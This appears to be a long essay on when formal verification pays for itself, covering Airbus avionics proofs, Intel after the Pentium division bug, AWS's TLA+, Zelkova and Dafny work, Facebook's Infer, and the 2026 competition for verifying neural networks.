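The assumption about x deserves the most attention because the proof doesn't apply if a faulty sensor supplies 200. DO-178 requires engineers to verify abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

Most of these proofs are about source code, so engineers must also show that the compiler preserves what they proved. They usually do this by restricting the language, choosing cautious compiler settings and testing the finished program on the real hardware. They rarely qualify the compiler itself, because that takes so much work, though the engine maker MTU has qualified the CompCert compiler for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

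### Proof at Airbus

Airbus had started using formal methods long before DO-333. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the company began moving formal tools from research to its software teams in 2001, and that by 2002 it was using what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes the requirements for each C function in logic, the code is produced in a separate step, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets them. When Caveat fails, the engineer can guide it or find out why the property is false. The older rules did not provide for this, so Airbus negotiated it with the authorities as an alternative method of compliance.

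Airbus has replaced some unit tests with these proofs on critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It still tests how the functions work together, because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. Airbus engineers helped write that article, so this is the company's own assessment rather than an independent audit.

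Maintenance can easily decide the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit tests cost $1 million to create and $0.2 million to update for each release, while proofs cost $1.2 million and $0.05 million. After n releases, the proofs are cheaper if

1.2 + 0.05n < 1.0 + 0.2n

which holds from the second release onwards. After ten releases, the company has spent $1.7 million on proofs instead of $3 million on tests. Aircraft software stays in service for decades, so it is likely to go through many releases.

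Airbus has also adopted tools that need no human-written proof. One is Astrée, developed by French academic researchers, which checks programs for errors such as dividing by zero. It calculates which values each variable could have, without running the program. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program sets y to x − x. An analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that y lies between −10 and 10, so it warns that 1/(y + 5) might divide by zero, although y is always 0. Since the estimated range includes every value that can occur, a program with no warnings has no such errors. But engineers must investigate each false alarm, and thousands of them would make the tool useless.

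Astrée's developers solved this by specialising it for control programs that Airbus generates automatically from diagrams, and designed it to handle the calculations common in them. In 2003 they used it to prove the absence of run-time errors in the A340's main flight-control software, which had 132,000 lines of C. Souyris and colleagues later reported successful analyses of 500,000 lines, with almost no false alarms on programs of the intended type. A few experts' work therefore served a large amount of code, because most of the analysis was automatic. Astrée would be less precise on other kinds of program.

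Dassault, which makes business jets, has experimented with similar tools since 2004 to check that its flight-control software copes with abnormal inputs. One automatic method proved about 85% of the required properties, and automated theorem provers handled the rest. Dassault couldn't calculate a saving over testing, because its engineers had previously justified these properties by hand.

The contractor Matra also relied on proof when it wrote the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra used the B method, in which engineers begin with an abstract specification and add detail in steps, proving each step, until a program can translate the result into ordinary code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported that 115,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. Tools found about 92% of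 these automatically, and the rest took about seven person-months. Matra dropped unit tests for this software, so the proofs again replaced work it would otherwise have paid for. ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues (2019) describe many successful railway applications since, but they found little systematic information about how widely companies use formal tools.

### What American aerospace engineers said

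Certification credit has not made proof routine across the aerospace industry. In *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, Davis (2013) asked 31 people at American aerospace companies and government agencies about barriers to adopting formal methods. The survey, which the US Air Force paid for, counted simpler kinds of automatic code analysis as formal methods. Eighteen of the 31 said use had increased over the previous five years, and two said it had decreased.

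The survey's poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, sorts the interviewees' 120 answers about barriers as follows.

| Barrier | Answers | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | Engineers and managers know too little about formal methods |
| Tools | 20 | The tools are hard to use and don't work together |
| Industrial environment | 16 | The analysis takes too long for the project's schedule |
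| Engineering practice | 11 | The requirements are uncertain |
| Certification | 11 | Authorities give no credit or are reluctant to change |
| Misconceptions | 11 | People are sceptical, sometimes because of past failures |
| Scalability | 10 | The methods can't handle large systems |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing |
| Cost | 6 | The analysis is too expensive or too risky |

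Cost comes last, but complaints about time and risk are partly complaints about cost. The sample is also too unrepresentative for the ranking to reassure advocates. Davis chose people with a known interest in formal methods, and 11 of the 31 worked for her own employer, Rockwell Collins. Only three managed people who used the methods. Managers who had lost interest after seeing the price would hardly appear in such a sample.

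DO-178C was less than two years old when Davis reported, so some complaints about missing credit may have faded since. Others would be harder to resolve. Interviewees said authorities in different countries would have to agree on the credit and certifiers needed training to judge a proof. They also said nobody knew whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court, a question VIPER's buyers never got answered either.

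Of 76 suggested remedies, 29 concerned education, while only five would require formal methods and four would change certification. But Davis concluded that a decision at the top to use formal methods would overcome most of the barriers other than education and tools. Some use of formal methods may also go unnoticed. Miller argues in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that people still associate the term "formal methods" with early prototypes, so they don't recognise the successful tools that grew out of them.

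### Why aviation kept using proof

No aircraft maker can undercut its competitors by selling an uncertified airliner, but a government office that found A1 systems too expensive could waive the requirement and buy an ordinary computer. Vendors therefore had a reason to seek an Orange Book rating only if customers insisted on it, and few did.

The aviation rule also changes the break-even calculation in a way that A1 did not. If C is the cost of the tests and reviews that a proof replaces, a company should buy the proof when

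C + s × Δp × L × T > S + P + U × T

where the other terms are as before: the company's share of the losses avoided on the left, and the cost of specification, proof and upkeep on the right. For A1, C was close to zero. Vendors had to do the formal work in addition to the usual testing, and then pay for years of evaluation. At Airbus, C is large because unit testing is compulsory and expensive. The proof can be worth buying even if Δp is nearly zero and the aircraft becomes no safer.

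Airbus could also start small, by proving individual functions while keeping its other tests. If a proof failed, it could write some tests instead of abandoning the product. DEC needed a complete operating-system kernel, a specification of the whole design and the evaluators' approval before it could sell anything as A1.

The order of events matters too. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who describe the drafting of DO-333, came from Airbus, NASA, the French aerospace laboratory Onera and an engine-controls company. Airbus had used unit proof for about nine years by the time the supplement appeared, so its drafters knew that engineers could do what it allowed. The Orange Book was based on guesses about both the technology and the demand. It expected vendors to start with easy ratings and move up as the market grew, but the market for the higher ratings never developed.

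DO-333 is therefore limited evidence that rules can create demand for proof. Airbus wanted to use proof before the rule existed, and the rule made that easier. The demand came from the older obligation to verify aircraft software thoroughly by some means. In an industry without that obligation, certification credit would be worth little, because companies would have few compulsory tests that a proof could replace.

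## Chips and cloud services, where companies pay for proof unprompted

Intel and Amazon adopted formal verification without a regulator requiring it. Intel greatly expanded its use after a faulty division circuit cost it $475 million in 1994. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, began checking its designs mathematically in 2011 and now checks its customers' security settings the same way. Both companies expected the work to pay for itself, which is good evidence that verification doesn't always lose to cheaper methods.

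### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers much as people do in long division, producing one digit of the answer at a time. It worked in base 4, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It chose each digit by looking up the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder in a table on the chip.

Negative digits let the chip make up for a slightly wrong choice later, but only within limits. Suppose a step should produce a 2 and produces a 0. Even if every later digit is a 2, together they add only

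2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of a unit in the current place, so the answer never catches up. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 where they should have held 2. When someone divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Such errors were rare. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that they can occur only if the divisor's binary form has six ones in a row, in positions 5 to 10. About one divisor in 64 has that pattern, and most divisions by those numbers still come out right. According to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*, Intel said a user would see an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said once in 24 days and stopped selling Pentium machines. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip.

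Intel blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table. Ken Shirriff examined the chip's circuits for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found 16 missing entries, of which only five cause errors. He traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Ordinary testing is bad at finding this kind of mistake, because engineers who believe the chip can never reach an entry have no reason to write a test for it. A proof would have failed at those five entries, because it has to establish that the chip never reaches an empty one.

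Over the following years, Intel made proofs about arithmetic circuits a normal part of processor design. For the Core i7, launched in 2008, its engineers used formal verification as the main check on the part of the processor that executes instructions. They reported spending about 20 person-years on this and dropping the usual tests, which try to exercise as much of the design as possible. At an illustrative $200,000 per person-year, the work would have cost $4 million, less than 1% of the Pentium charge. It would have been worth the money if it cut the chance of another such recall by one percentage point, even without counting the savings from the tests it replaced.

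### Why chip makers can't just patch

A software company can often fix a bug before many people notice. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* explains that Facebook can send corrections to its website several times a day. Phone apps are harder to fix because new versions go out weekly and some people don't install them. Chips are even harder to fix. Makers can work around some faults with a software update, but for others they have to manufacture a new chip and replace any faulty ones they have already sold.

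Many errors also cost the maker money before any customer is involved. A company that finds a serious fault in its first manufactured samples has to correct the design and manufacture it again, which delays the product. The maker therefore bears much more of the loss than most software companies do, so proof more often saves it more than it costs.

SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* reports that 30 to 35% of chip designs use formal tools, citing a long-running survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells such tools. One main use is property checking, in which an engineer writes a statement such as "two devices never control the bus at the same time" and a solver tries to prove it. The other is automatic tools with ready-made checks, which people who aren't specialists can run. SemiWiki attributes about half of reported use to the automatic tools.

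SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that engineers in the 2022 survey used property checking on 35% of designs and automatic checks on 32%. Siemens calculated that property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012 and automatic checks by 6%. Property checking was much more common on designs with over 10 million gates. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes formal verification as still growing, but the survey's recruitment method changed that year. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing results directly across the change.

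Formal tools have not made chip design reliable. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 320 people working on chips and 284 working on reprogrammable ones, and reports that verification takes about half of project time. Only 5% of the chip group said their first manufactured version was good enough to sell, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens doesn't blame any single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for remaking a chip, but so are firmware, power and timing problems, many of which a proof about the logic would not cover.

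### Amazon's models of its own designs

AWS started by checking designs instead of code. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes how the company's engineers wrote short models of their systems in TLA+, a mathematical language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A model defines what each part of the system may do next, including crashing or losing a message. A model checker then searches a system of limited size for any order of events that breaks a stated rule, such as "the system never loses saved data".

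Chris Newcombe, who introduced TLA+ at AWS, at first ignored formal methods because they were reputed to suit only tiny problems. He changed his mind after a researcher used a similar language to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-known design from MIT. His colleagues had little time to spare until AWS launched its database DynamoDB in January 2012. Tim Rath, who designed how DynamoDB copies data between machines, had already tested his design heavily and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a model in a couple of weeks. Using ten rented machines, the model checker found a data-loss bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger and that design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed.

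| System | Lines in the model | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 file storage, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, copying data | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS disk storage, managing volumes | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | None; it missed one because nobody had asked it to check for that type of bug |
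| Lock manager, copying data | 318 | One bug; it also confirmed that an aggressive optimisation was safe |

By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. Newcombe and colleagues persuaded other engineers partly by avoiding the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They called TLA+ "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and named their presentation "Debugging Designs".

These models don't prove that the code follows the design, and Newcombe and colleagues admit that they don't know whether it does. Nor could AWS use the models to predict the slowdowns that can cripple a large system when, for example, customers facing delays keep repeating their requests. AWS paid for a limited check on the part of the work where mistakes were hardest to find, which was much cheaper than proving all the code and probably a better use of its money.

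Newcombe and colleagues said that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. But in 2025 Brooker and Desai reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as more teams tried it. The early users, some of whom had learned it in their evenings, were probably unusually keen. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which programmers describe a design as a set of machines that send one another messages. A newer tool compares the logs of running systems with the P model, so engineers can partly check that the code matches the design.

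The models also made AWS's products faster, because engineers could check whether a risky improvement broke anything. While modeling the Aurora database, engineers found a way to cut the communication needed to save a distributed transaction from two round trips to one and a half. Another project sped up RSA encryption on one of Amazon's own processors by up to 94% and used a proof assistant to prove the new code correct. Airbus got a similar benefit from CompCert.

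### Checking an access policy with a solver

AWS customers control who can see their files by writing policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny access. A request succeeds if some rule allows it and no rule denies it. Rules can interact in ways their writers don't expect, and a mistake can make private files public.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, which AWS built to find such mistakes. One of their examples is a policy for a university course, with two rules:

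- Anyone may read any file in the folder `cs240`.
- Students may not read `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

Suppose the lecturer wants only students and teaching assistants to use the folder. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula about a request, in which p is the person, a is the action and r is the file. Slightly simplified, it is:

a = read ∧ r is in cs240 ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = Answer.pdf)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To ask whether an outsider can get in, Zelkova adds the condition

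p ≠ student ∧ p ≠ assistant

and a solver searches for values that make everything true. It can choose p = stranger, a = read and r = Answer.pdf. The file is in the folder, and the part in brackets is false because a stranger isn't a student. So anyone on the internet can read the exam answers, except the students.

A safer policy lets students read the exam, and lets assistants read both the exam and the answers:

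(p = student ∧ a = read ∧ r = Exam.pdf) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ a = read ∧ (r = Exam.pdf ∨ r = Answer.pdf))

where ∨ means "or". The first half requires p to be a student and the second requires p to be an assistant, and the added condition rules out both. No values work, which proves that no outsider can read anything, whatever files the folder contains. The solver didn't have to try every possible name.

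The lecturer doesn't need to know any of this. The web page for managing S3 storage labels each such folder "Public" or "Not public". AWS's specialists had to translate the policy language into logic and write the question only once. Nearly every customer wants this specification, so customers don't have to write their own.

In 2018 Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of queries a day, 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, later put AWS's solver use at more than a billion calls a day, including some about its own code and hardware. AWS has also found ways to avoid calling a solver. *Block Public Access* (2020) describes a feature that checks millions of S3 policies daily and can usually determine whether a policy allows public access from its form alone.

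Questions whose answers depend on what the customer wants were harder to automate. Security engineers could write their own rules for Zelkova, but most customers would not. AWS therefore built a service that lists the outsiders who have access, so the customer can decide whether each one should. The team took a couple of years to arrive at this idea, though it seems obvious now.

Specialists also have to maintain the solvers. If a solver runs out of time on a policy, AWS has to treat the folder as public and may block access to it, which could lock out legitimate users. When a newer version of one solver was slower on some questions, AWS ran it alongside the old one.

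### Replacing the code that decides

Zelkova analyses policies, but another program decides whether to allow each request to AWS, and it runs a billion times a second. AWS decided to replace that program in 2019 because engineers were finding it harder and harder to be sure that a change wouldn't break something for existing customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project that followed.

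The team wrote the new program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that passes most of the proof work to solvers. They needed about five lines of specification and proof for each line of the program, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. Specification, proof and programming together took about a third of the effort. Another third went into translating the result into readable Java that the engineers who ran the old program could review, and the last third went into testing.

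The tests mattered because the specification was wrong in places. To keep it simple, the team had left milliseconds out of time comparisons. The old program used them, so the old and new programs sometimes gave different answers. No proof could have revealed this, because the new code matched its specification. The team found the differences by running both programs on real requests, and went through eight versions before the programs agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, equivalent to about 12 days of all AWS traffic. The new program went live in 2024 without incident.

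It was also about three times as fast. A rewrite without proofs might have been faster too, so the whole speedup can't be credited to the proof. But the proof let the team keep optimising a program that AWS could not risk breaking, and Chakarov and colleagues saw no errors from those optimisations.

AWS used a cheaper method for Cedar, a policy language it designed with proof in mind and introduced in 2023. Engineers proved properties of a simple model of Cedar, wrote the real program separately, and tested the two against each other with random inputs. The proofs uncovered four bugs in the part that checks policies for mistakes. This method gives less assurance than proving the program itself correct, but engineers can write the program in whatever way makes it fast.

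Cedar also shows how later proofs can take less work. *SymCert* describes a set of verified parts for building tools that analyse Cedar policies. With these parts, modelling five analyses and proving them correct took one working day. Three later extensions took four to eight days each. Galois saw hardly any such reduction in effort in its work on Amazon's cryptographic library.

### Infer, which gives up the guarantee

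Facebook, now part of Meta, chose to find many bugs quickly instead of proving that none remained. Its tool Infer grew out of academic research on proving programs correct, which led to a start-up that Facebook bought in 2013. Infer summarises what each procedure in a program can do, then uses the summaries to trace possible errors from one procedure to another. When a programmer changes something, Infer doesn't have to reanalyse the whole program, so it usually finishes within about 15 minutes.

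At first the Infer team ran Infer every night on Facebook's entire Android app and sent 20 to 30 of the reports to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Programmers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer post its reports as comments on new changes during code review, and programmers fixed over 70%. The analysis and the share of false alarms, which the team thought was below 20%, were the same, but programmers now heard about a problem while they were still thinking about the code. Facebook put the fix rate at around 80% when it released Infer to the public. By 2019 Facebook's programmers had fixed more than 100,000 of the problems Infer reported.

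The team had hoped to prove that programs had no data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Then the engineers behind the Android news feed asked for help. They were about to let hundreds of pieces of code run at the same time, and couldn't wait another year for a proof tool. The team gave them a faster tool that could miss races. Instead of the original guarantee, the team proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real races.

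This reverses the guarantee that Airbus gets from Astrée. A warning from Infer is probably worth reading, but code without warnings may still contain bugs. That is a sensible tradeoff for a news feed, where a missed bug may crash an app and a false alarm wastes a programmer's time. Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan, its tool for finding security holes, because a missed hole could expose people's private data. Zoncolan can analyse 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes, and it found 43% of the company's severe security bugs.

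### What made proof worth buying

Intel and AWS stood to lose a lot from failures in their own products, but the losses did not automatically fall on them. Intel first called the Pentium bug minor and paid for replacements only after public pressure. If an AWS customer makes private files public by mistake, the customer suffers first. AWS presumably pays for Zelkova because customers who trust its security are more likely to stay. A company can therefore have a reason to prevent its customers' losses, provided those customers can see the problem and take their business elsewhere.

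Automation matters because it lets the number of users grow without a matching growth in the number of experts. Suppose, for illustration, that AWS employed 50 specialists on its solvers at $200,000 a year each. At a billion calls a day, their work would cost about 0.003 cents per call. If customers asked twice as many questions, AWS would need more computers but hardly any more specialists. This kind of verification is compute-scalable once experts have built the tool, although they must redo much of the work for each new kind of question.

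Heavy use can also justify slow, expensive work by hand. Fewer than 3,000 lines of Dafny code took four years, but they run a billion times a second and one company collects the savings. The benefits of a new seL4 proof, by contrast, go to many organisations.

None of this has removed the shortage of experts. Brooker and Desai name steep learning curves and the need for specialised knowledge as the main barriers to formal methods, and add that even top universities rarely teach the basics. AWS can afford to train its own people because it has so many uses for them. A smaller company with one critical program would have to pay for much of the same expertise but could use it only once.

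## Proving properties of neural networks

Intel and Amazon could prove things about their circuits and security rules because engineers had decided what each part should do. Nobody decides what each part of a neural network should do. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and most of them have no meaning that a person could check. Researchers can still prove some things about networks. In 2026 the best tool settled 94% of the questions in the field's main competition, where the largest network had 138 million parameters. But most of those questions were only about whether a small change to an input could change the network's answer. Nobody has proved that a modern chatbot is safe in any broad sense, mainly because nobody can state mathematically what that would mean. More money could improve the tools, but it would do much less to help researchers define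 safety mathematically.

### Stating the property

A network is a function f that turns an input, such as a picture, into outputs, such as a score for each possible label. To verify it, someone chooses a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs S. A tool then tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

or to find an input in X that breaks the rule.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that recommend turns to keep aircraft from colliding. Each has five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. X might contain every situation in which that aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, and S might contain every output that doesn't recommend "clear of conflict". Engineers can specify both sets because the inputs are physical quantities and the outputs are a short list of manoeuvres.

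Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of cats, so researchers usually try to prove local robustness instead. They take one picture that the network labels correctly, let X contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and let S contain the outputs that give the same label. This avoids having to define a cat, because a person has already labelled the original. But the guarantee covers only the pictures in X, so a network can be provably robust around a thousand test pictures and still mislabel the next one.

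### Bounds by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is y = a₁ + a₂, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the range of each neuron in turn. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This range neither proves nor refutes the property.

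In fact y never exceeds 2. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval propagation misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent. The error can grow quickly in deeper networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used interval bounds in place of better ones at some layers of a six-layer network, and the final bounds moved by more than 700.

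A method called CROWN keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs. For z between −2 and 2, the straight line z/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(z). Replacing both neurons with that line gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Now x₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still too high, because a straight line fits a bent function poorly.

Branch-and-bound removes the approximation by splitting the problem. If a neuron's sum is positive or zero, the neuron is "on" and ReLU leaves the sum unchanged. If the sum is negative, the neuron is "off" and outputs 0.

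| Case | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Too high, so split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so the property holds.

However, each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. With 30 uncertain neurons there may be about a billion cases, and with 40 about a trillion. Tools avoid checking most of them one by one by settling large groups at once, as in the first row of the table, but they can't always do so. The general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to quickly solve a huge range of other problems that people consider hard.

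### What graphics processors changed

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, and again in 2026. Much of its success comes from running on graphics processors (GPUs). Verifiers need a line below each ReLU as well as one above, and any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. The "alpha" part of the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound, using much the same technique that trains a network. The "beta" part builds the on-or-off choices into the same calculation, so the tool doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. Bounding thousands of cases then becomes a set of large matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do all at once.

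This made network verification partly compute-scalable. Some of the ACAS Xu questions originally took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) also reports on a deliberately simple entry that used CROWN's bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that are true, so the extra computation spent on splitting matters a lot.

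But returns from extra computing power diminish quickly. In the worst case, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more uncertain neurons. One group ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. If the questions ran one after another, those timeouts took about 830 hours.

Memory is another limit, because the standard tools need a network's weights and the formulas for its bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two GPUs and got identical bounds with 34 to 39% less peak memory on wide networks. When they added branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and splitting the weights doesn't reduce the memory those slopes use.

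### The 2026 competition

The main part of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions, in 24 sets, about networks with from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Everything in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
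| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows safety rules | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the picture | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

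The overall 94% is hard to interpret because entrants vote on which questions count and the winning team proposed seven of the 24 sets, though it removed many easy questions from some of those. The simple entry without splitting settled 46% of the total.

The tools are also less trustworthy than a proof assistant. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including one penalty for the winner. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. That result is weak evidence because the designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so the questions would rarely expose a tool that claimed a proof too easily. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. At present, users must trust the whole verifier,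 and usually also the assumption that the network's rounded arithmetic behaves like exact arithmetic.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

The largest openly available language models have more than a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, but size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled all of the questions about VGG-16 and only 62% of those about the small vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters.

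One reason is the size of X. If only one pixel can change, most neurons stay on or stay off, so there is little to split. Training also matters, since some methods produce networks that are much easier to verify. Another reason is the kind of arithmetic the network uses. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, have "attention" steps that multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A tool that treats the two as independent again gets loose bounds. To make verification feasible, the vision-transformer questions use networks with only two or three layers and a replacement for one standard component.

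Language models also run repeatedly. Each word, or part of a word, that a model produces becomes part of its next input, so a 500-word answer takes at least 500 passes through the network, and errors in the bounds can build up with each pass. Most VNN-COMP questions concern a single pass. A sister competition covers networks that control a moving system, where each output affects the next input (Sasaki, 2026), but those controllers are far smaller than a language model.

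A verifier that could handle a trillion parameters might still be unable to prove anything interesting about a chatbot, but a much smaller advance might be enough to prove something useful about a controller with a few physical inputs.

### Nobody can write down "does no harm"

Even if the tools had no limits, someone would still have to define S, the set of acceptable outputs. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so S has to be defined by a rule rather than a list. The rule can't depend on the text alone, because whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. For example, most people would use an explanation of which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas to avoid mixing them, but a few might use it to make the gas.

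One way to define S is to train a second network, g, to score how harmful a text is, and let S be the texts that score below some limit. This specification is precise, but a model can satisfy it and still produce dangerous texts that g wrongly scores below the limit. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme instead defines harm inside a mathematical model of the world.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show how much a precise specification can leave out. They detect, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Researchers collected paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. It found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample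 may be a point that no real sentence produces. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box. It also applies only to the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not to the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

### Narrower guarantees for language models

Researchers have recently tried to prove more modest things about language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether GPT-2 behaves the same when its embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, change slightly. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters. For the first layer, they proved that certain parts keep attending to the same word. This guarantee is deductive, meaning that it follows by logic from the model's parameters. For the whole model, they found no counterexamples in 450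 tests, but this result isn't a proof because it relies on an error estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of two.

The allowed changes were also tiny, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the original is the only sentence in X. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per example.

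Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified something else. Researchers often study a language model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, with parts that people can label, such as "pathogen". An auditor who relies on those labels needs to know that the stand-in behaves like the real layer. For every internal state H in a chosen region, Ladner and Althoff prove that

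the largest difference between layer(H) and stand-in(H) is at most δ

and look for the smallest δ they can prove. This is deductive for a single layer. But verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they drew the region around internal states that they had observed for altered sentences. Special training cut δ by about 90% for one GPT-2 stand-in. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active features would survive a rewording.

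In the same paper, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. A better verifier wouldn't fix this, because no tool can prove that a model is robust when it isn't.

*BEAVER* (2025) gives deductive bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt obeys a rule. The model assigns an exact probability to each possible next token, so a program can explore the possible replies, starting with the most likely, and add up their probabilities. Suppose that replies that obey the rule account for 70% of the probability so far, replies that break it account for 10%, and the program hasn't examined the rest. The chance that the model obeys the rule is then between 70% and 90%, and more computing narrows that range. The method only works for rules that a program can check, and the guarantee covers only one prompt, while an attacker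 can choose any prompt.

Statistical guarantees can cover many prompts. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no harmful reply, the true rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This works for a model of any size because it doesn't require examining the model's internals. Singh (2026), in *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, argues that people are wrong to dismiss formal methods as unscalable, and says that his group can certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic replies in conversation. Certificates for whole conversations usually rest on such sampling. They are more informative than a plain test score because they specify which conversations they cover and with what confidence. But at a rate of 0.03%, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 30,000 harmful replies daily, and a low average rate does not protect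 against attackers.

### What more money could buy

Computing time for research is easy to fund. VNN-COMP's organisers worry about the cost of computing and have published their test platform so that teams can do trial runs on their own machines. Yet even if all 13 tools had run out of time on every question, one full run would have taken about 1,900 hours and cost less than $5,000 at an illustrative $2.50 an hour. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. A small grant could pay for tests with larger networks and longer time limits.

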